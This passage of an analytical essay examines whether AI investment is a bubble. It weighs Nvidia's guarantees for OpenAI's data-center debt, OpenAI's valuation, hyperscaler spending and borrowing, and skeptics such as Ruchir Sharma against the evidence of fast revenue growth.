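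A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless the borrower or tenant fails to pay, and it can be worth a great deal to the project. If it lowered the interest rate on $105 billion of debt from 15% to 9%, the extremes of the ranges Kahn gave for startups and established companies, it would save $6.3 billion a year. But Nvidia would probably have to pay when its own sales were falling, because OpenAI is most likely to miss its rent when demand for AI is weak. Nvidia could lose only the money it had already spent on shares, whereas the guarantee might require it to find new cash during a slump.

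By October 25, 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees, which could total $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That maximum is less than two quarters' earnings at Nvidia's latest quarterly profit of $64.9 billion, reported in Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). It is also 25% of Nvidia's annualized revenue of $463 billion, based on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, which is close to Lucent's 24%. The main difference is that Nvidia currently has enough cash to pay, which Lucent lacked.

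Nvidia withheld $70 billion of its planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which was a rough test of whether its money had created the demand for its chips. Its revenue still doubled in a year, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its November filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue, which supports the reply to the skeptics, because companies with large profits of their own were doing most of the buying. The evidence is not conclusive, since hyperscalers such as Microsoft also rent computing power to OpenAI. Sales to the group that includes AI cloud companies, some of which Nvidia has financed, were growing faster, at 195% a year.

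The skeptics have the stronger argument about OpenAI. Nvidia's $30 billion investment and its guarantee of up to $105 billion total more than the original $100 billion, and OpenAI is unlikely to have promised to use one supplier's equipment if it could have borrowed as cheaply alone. Its business is growing quickly. One investor on a podcast that SaaStr summarized put its 2026 revenue at just under $30 billion, compared with about $12.5 billion in 2025. But the $350 billion chip purchase under discussion in July would equal nearly twelve years of revenue at the 2026 level. The lack of guarantee payments also doesn't show that OpenAI can afford the Ohio lease. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang's departure, said in November that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way.

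## Whether "bubble" is the right word

On the November 22, 2025, episode of Slate Money, "Good Riddance to Larry Summers", the hosts asked what people mean by "AI bubble" and whether the term fits. People were using it loosely. A day earlier, Bateman and Zitron (2025) had debated the boom in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer, was among the first to call AI a bubble. Within three sentences, Jon Bateman's introduction went from an "investment mania" in data centers to a possible stock market crash, a recession and financial contagion abroad.

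The word "bubble" conflates at least three claims: that publicly traded shares are overpriced, that private companies such as OpenAI are worth less than investors have paid, and that companies are building more data centers than customers will need. Any of these can be true without the others. Amazon's revenue grew in 2001 while its shares were collapsing, so a share price can be far too high even when demand is real. And if companies build too many data centers, Microsoft could lose a lot of money on them and still be worth its market price because of its other businesses.

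Salmon and his co-hosts came back to AI money repeatedly over the following months. Slate's notes for these episodes mostly describe what the hosts discussed, so they are better evidence of the questions Salmon took up than of his answers. They do not establish that he holds any of the three claims.

### Shares on the stock market

By October 2025 the IMF, the Bank of England, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi were warning that valuations were reaching levels last seen in the dot-com crash. John Thornhill listed these warnings in a Financial Times column that the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences reproduced. Technology investors had replied that a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves useful things behind, is different from a "bad" speculative one. Thornhill thought both were probably under way.

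A high valuation means investors are paying a lot for each dollar of current profit, which can be reasonable if profit is growing fast. Suppose a company's shares cost 40 times its yearly profit. If the share price doesn't change and profit grows 30% a year, that multiple falls to 14 in four years, compared with 33 if profit grows 5% a year. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to November 2026, so the argument over its shares is about how long its profits will last.

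Investors did not buy into AI indiscriminately. Other countries' stock markets did better than America's in 2025. The hosts of Slate Money discussed this, and AI's part in the American market, in "Schrödinger's Equities", an episode from the turn of the year. In February 2026 a small update from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wiped billions off the value of subscription software companies. Investors sold because they expected AI to work well enough to replace some of that software. By March they were also pushing down the hyperscalers' share prices because those companies were spending so much, according to The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026).

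Allbirds is better evidence for a bubble. In April 2026 the company, which sells sneakers, announced that it was moving into AI infrastructure. According to Slate's notes for that week's show, Salmon, Spiers and Peck explained why this "absurd-sounding venture" was a "pretty clever piece of financial engineering". This is the firmest opinion on AI investment that the notes attribute to Salmon, though they attribute it equally to Spiers and Peck. It is also compatible with thinking that AI shares are overpriced, since the plan is clever partly because buyers may overpay. A listed company can sell new shares, and if the public will pay more for an AI infrastructure company than for a shoe company, the switch may raise money before the company has rented out any chips.

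In June the guest host Mary Childs explained why ordinary investors were finding it harder to avoid AI. According to Slate's notes, index funds were bending their rules for companies like SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. An index fund buys every company in its index, usually in proportion to market value, without judging whether the price is sensible. Childs's point shows who would lose money in a crash, but it is weaker evidence that the shares are overpriced now, since index funds buy underpriced companies in the same way.

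### The price of OpenAI

*The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast by Sebastian Mallaby and Rebecca Patterson, described the risk as "not a broad AI bubble, but an OpenAI bubble specifically". One good reason to treat OpenAI separately is that it is a private company. Investors who think Nvidia's shares are overpriced can push the price down by selling them, or by borrowing some and betting on a fall. Investors who think a private company is overpriced can usually do little except decline to invest, so the most enthusiastic buyers set the price.

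OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025 was about 40 times that year's revenue. At the same valuation, the revenue expected for 2026 would have lowered the multiple to about 17. This expected growth is the best argument that the valuation was not foolish. But OpenAI was losing a great deal of money, and a company that loses money on its sales cannot justify its valuation just by selling more.

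OpenAI's funding round in the spring of 2026 brought in $122 billion, nearly ten times its 2025 revenue. On the April 4 episode, Salmon, Spiers and Peck discussed what the deal showed about private and public markets. Slate's notes say they also tried to "wrap their heads around the astronomical valuations" of OpenAI and SpaceX. The phrase describes the size of the valuations, and although it sounds skeptical, the notes don't call either company overvalued.

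Some of OpenAI's investors also wanted something besides shares. Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, provided a quarter of the round. Disney agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion, in a deal that set terms for using its characters in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The hosts discussed in one episode whether OpenAI could enforce those terms. About three months later, OpenAI decided to shut Sora down. An investor who gets chip orders or a licensing agreement along with the shares may pay more for them, so these investments are weaker evidence of OpenAI's value than a pension fund's investment of the same size would be.

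A bonus segment in June was about whether Anthropic and OpenAI were the new Coke and Pepsi. That would be good news for investors in both, because Coke and Pepsi have competed for generations and stayed very profitable, helped by the many customers who insist on one brand. But companies that use AI models through software can often switch to a cheaper one, such as DeepSeek's, so OpenAI's sales could keep rising for years without justifying its valuation.

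This claim has the most support of the three. OpenAI's valuation depends on profits the company has not yet made, in a market where prices are falling, and its suppliers are among the investors buying its shares.

### Too many data centers

Overbuilding should eventually show up as empty buildings and falling rents. Neither was evident in 2026, when cloud companies were short of capacity. That is reassuring about the data centers already open, but current spending is for data centers that will open in 2027 and 2028, and nobody can observe the demand for those yet.

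Lenders have to judge that demand years ahead. In a December article about fears of a glut, Fortune (2025) reported that at least $175 billion of credit deals in 2025 were tied to American data centers. Scott Wilcoxen, who runs digital infrastructure banking at JPMorgan, said the sums had outgrown any single part of the debt market: "It’s going to take all of them." By February 2026, Bloomberg's *AI’s $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (2026) likewise listed blue-chip bonds, junk debt and private credit as sources of the money.

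Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree thought some lenders were charging too little. Hyperscalers' bonds sometimes paid only about one percentage point a year more than US Treasury bonds, and he doubted that this was enough for "30 years of technological uncertainty". If lenders lost everything in a default, the extra point would roughly cover their average loss on a borrower with a 1% chance of defaulting each year, which is a 26% chance over 30 years. Lenders usually recover something, so they could break even if the chance of default were higher, but they would also want some reward for taking the risk.

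A one-in-four chance of default seems high for Microsoft or Alphabet, so on this arithmetic their lenders are not obviously foolish. It seems less high for a company whose main asset is one building full of chips, so Marks's worry applies more strongly to smaller developers and to special-purpose companies that borrow against a single site.

Alphabet borrowed for even longer in February 2026, issuing a 100-year bond that Salmon and his co-hosts discussed on the February 14 episode. Almost no one who buys such a bond cares about getting the principal back. At an interest rate of 6%, the principal due in 2126 accounts for 0.3% of the bond's value today, and the first 30 years of interest account for 83%. Buyers are betting that Alphabet as a whole will survive for a few decades. The bond isn't evidence that they expect today's data centers to earn money for a century, or even for ten years.

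### Cash and revenue in late 2026

By the fall of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning up to $740 billion in capital expenditure for the year, based on the sum of the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). That fits the $700 billion to $800 billion an analyst had projected in Quartz. Free cash flow covered only part of the spending. It had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

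Both sides can cite Alphabet as evidence. It had $110 billion in revenue in the first quarter, partly because of demand for AI computing. At that pace, its capital expenditure of up to $205 billion for the year would be as much as 47% of its revenue. Optimists point out that a company this profitable has negative free cash flow because it has chosen to build. If it halved its spending, its free cash flow would be positive again. OpenAI doesn't have that choice, because it needs investors' money to keep operating near its present size.

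Hyperscalers are becoming less free to stop spending, however. The $3 trillion in The Next Web's title is what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised to spend on data centers, equipment, energy and leases lasting up to 30 years. The total includes some unrelated items, but it is about four times what the four largest planned to spend in 2026. A hyperscaler that gives up on AI in 2028 will still owe much of its share.

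On the May 2 episode, Salmon, Spiers and Peck gave reasons to doubt that Alphabet's quarter was a sign of future growth. One was the changing "information economy" of the internet. Google earns most of its money from advertisements, many beside search results, and people who get their answers from a chatbot may search less. Alphabet could then succeed at AI but lose some of the profits that fund it.

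In June the show discussed Alphabet's unexpected plan to raise $80 billion for AI by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway. Selling shares is safer than borrowing because the company does not have to pay the money back. It is also most attractive when the share price is high, so a skeptic could take the sale as a hint that Alphabet's managers found the price generous. Berkshire's purchase is evidence against that reading, because Warren Buffett built the firm on conservative investing.

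Revenue is growing fast and is still far below spending. At its December 2025 pace, AI revenue came to $166 billion a year, less than a quarter of the four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026. But the buildings and chips will be in use for several years, so the fairer question is what revenue would have to be once the bills for them arrive. The projection in Quartz was for $4 trillion of capital expenditure over five years. Suppose that all of it goes on AI, two thirds on chips that last five years and one third on buildings and power that last twenty:

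- chips: $2.67 trillion ÷ 5 = $533 billion a year
- buildings and power: $1.33 trillion ÷ 20 = $67 billion a year
- total depreciation by the fifth year: $600 billion a year

Revenue would have to grow 29% a year for five years to reach $600 billion from the December 2025 pace. It has been growing much faster than that, which is the bulls' strongest point. The $600 billion leaves out electricity, staff, interest and any profit, so the real target is considerably higher.

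This growth has led at least one prominent commentator to reconsider. Derek Thompson, host of the podcast *Plain English*, was convinced in 2025 that AI would be one of the biggest bubbles in the history of capitalism, according to The Ringer, although he also published Azhar's argument that it was not one. By March 2026, the rise of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, was making him doubt that AI was a bubble. OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to becoming two of the fastest-growing companies ever. His guest Paul Kedrosky still called AI a bubble. So did Zitron, who was publishing essays with titles such as *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026) as late as December.

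### Debt and interest rates

*Google, Meta, and Oracle are on a $1 trillion borrowing spree* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a bond fund manager who expected "winners and losers" among the borrowers. Ruchir Sharma, the chair of Rockefeller International, fears a wider problem. He made the most complete skeptical case of the fall in *Foreign Affairs*. A Chinese account of his essay, 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) ("Who will burst the AI bubble?"), lists four excesses that he sees together: shares cost too much, people own too many of them, and companies are investing too much and borrowing too much. He believes that the technology is valuable and that great inventions tend to produce the biggest bubbles.

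Some of the debt he worries about is hard to see. A company that agrees to rent a data center for 15 years generally does not record the rent as a liability until the building is ready for use. Sharma expects leases and similar arrangements to add about $3 trillion to the hyperscalers' obligations over the next decade.

He also doubts the profits that optimists rely on. More than half of American corporate profits, he argues, come from the government's budget deficit, which exceeds 6% of GDP. He gets this from an accounting identity named after the economists Michał Kalecki and Jerome Levy:

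profits = investment + government deficit + trade balance + dividends − household saving

When the government spends more than it collects in taxes, the difference ends up as someone's income, and companies receive part of it. The identity is true by definition, but it cannot show that profits would fall by half without the deficit, because the other terms would change too. For example, households might save less. Investment is also on the right-hand side, so the AI boom is itself raising American companies' profits while it lasts, which weakens the bulls' case. Imports offset part of this, since money spent on chips made in Taiwan lowers the trade balance.

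Sharma expects the bond market to end the boom. The government and the technology companies are both borrowing heavily, and he told the Financial Times' *The Economics Show* in September that the two could collide, with rising Treasury yields making borrowing more expensive for everyone. The direct cost to the hyperscalers would be small. One extra percentage point on $1 trillion of debt is $10 billion a year, a little over 1% of what the four largest planned to spend in 2026. Share prices are more sensitive to higher yields. If investors require a return of 9% a year instead of 8%, a profit expected in 20 years is worth 17% less today, and AI shares depend heavily on distant profits. The companies most exposed are those that must keep raising money, such as OpenAI and the smaller data center developers.

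People who agree that AI is a bubble disagree about when it will burst. In early October 2026 Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater, said it was close to bursting, while the investor Mike Novogratz thought the bubble was enormous but the mania had not yet peaked. Sharma expects a crash to spread from the United States to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply much of the hardware, and to put many of the world's roughly 70,000 AI startups out of business. He thinks the survivors would keep improving the technology, though productivity gains might take decades.
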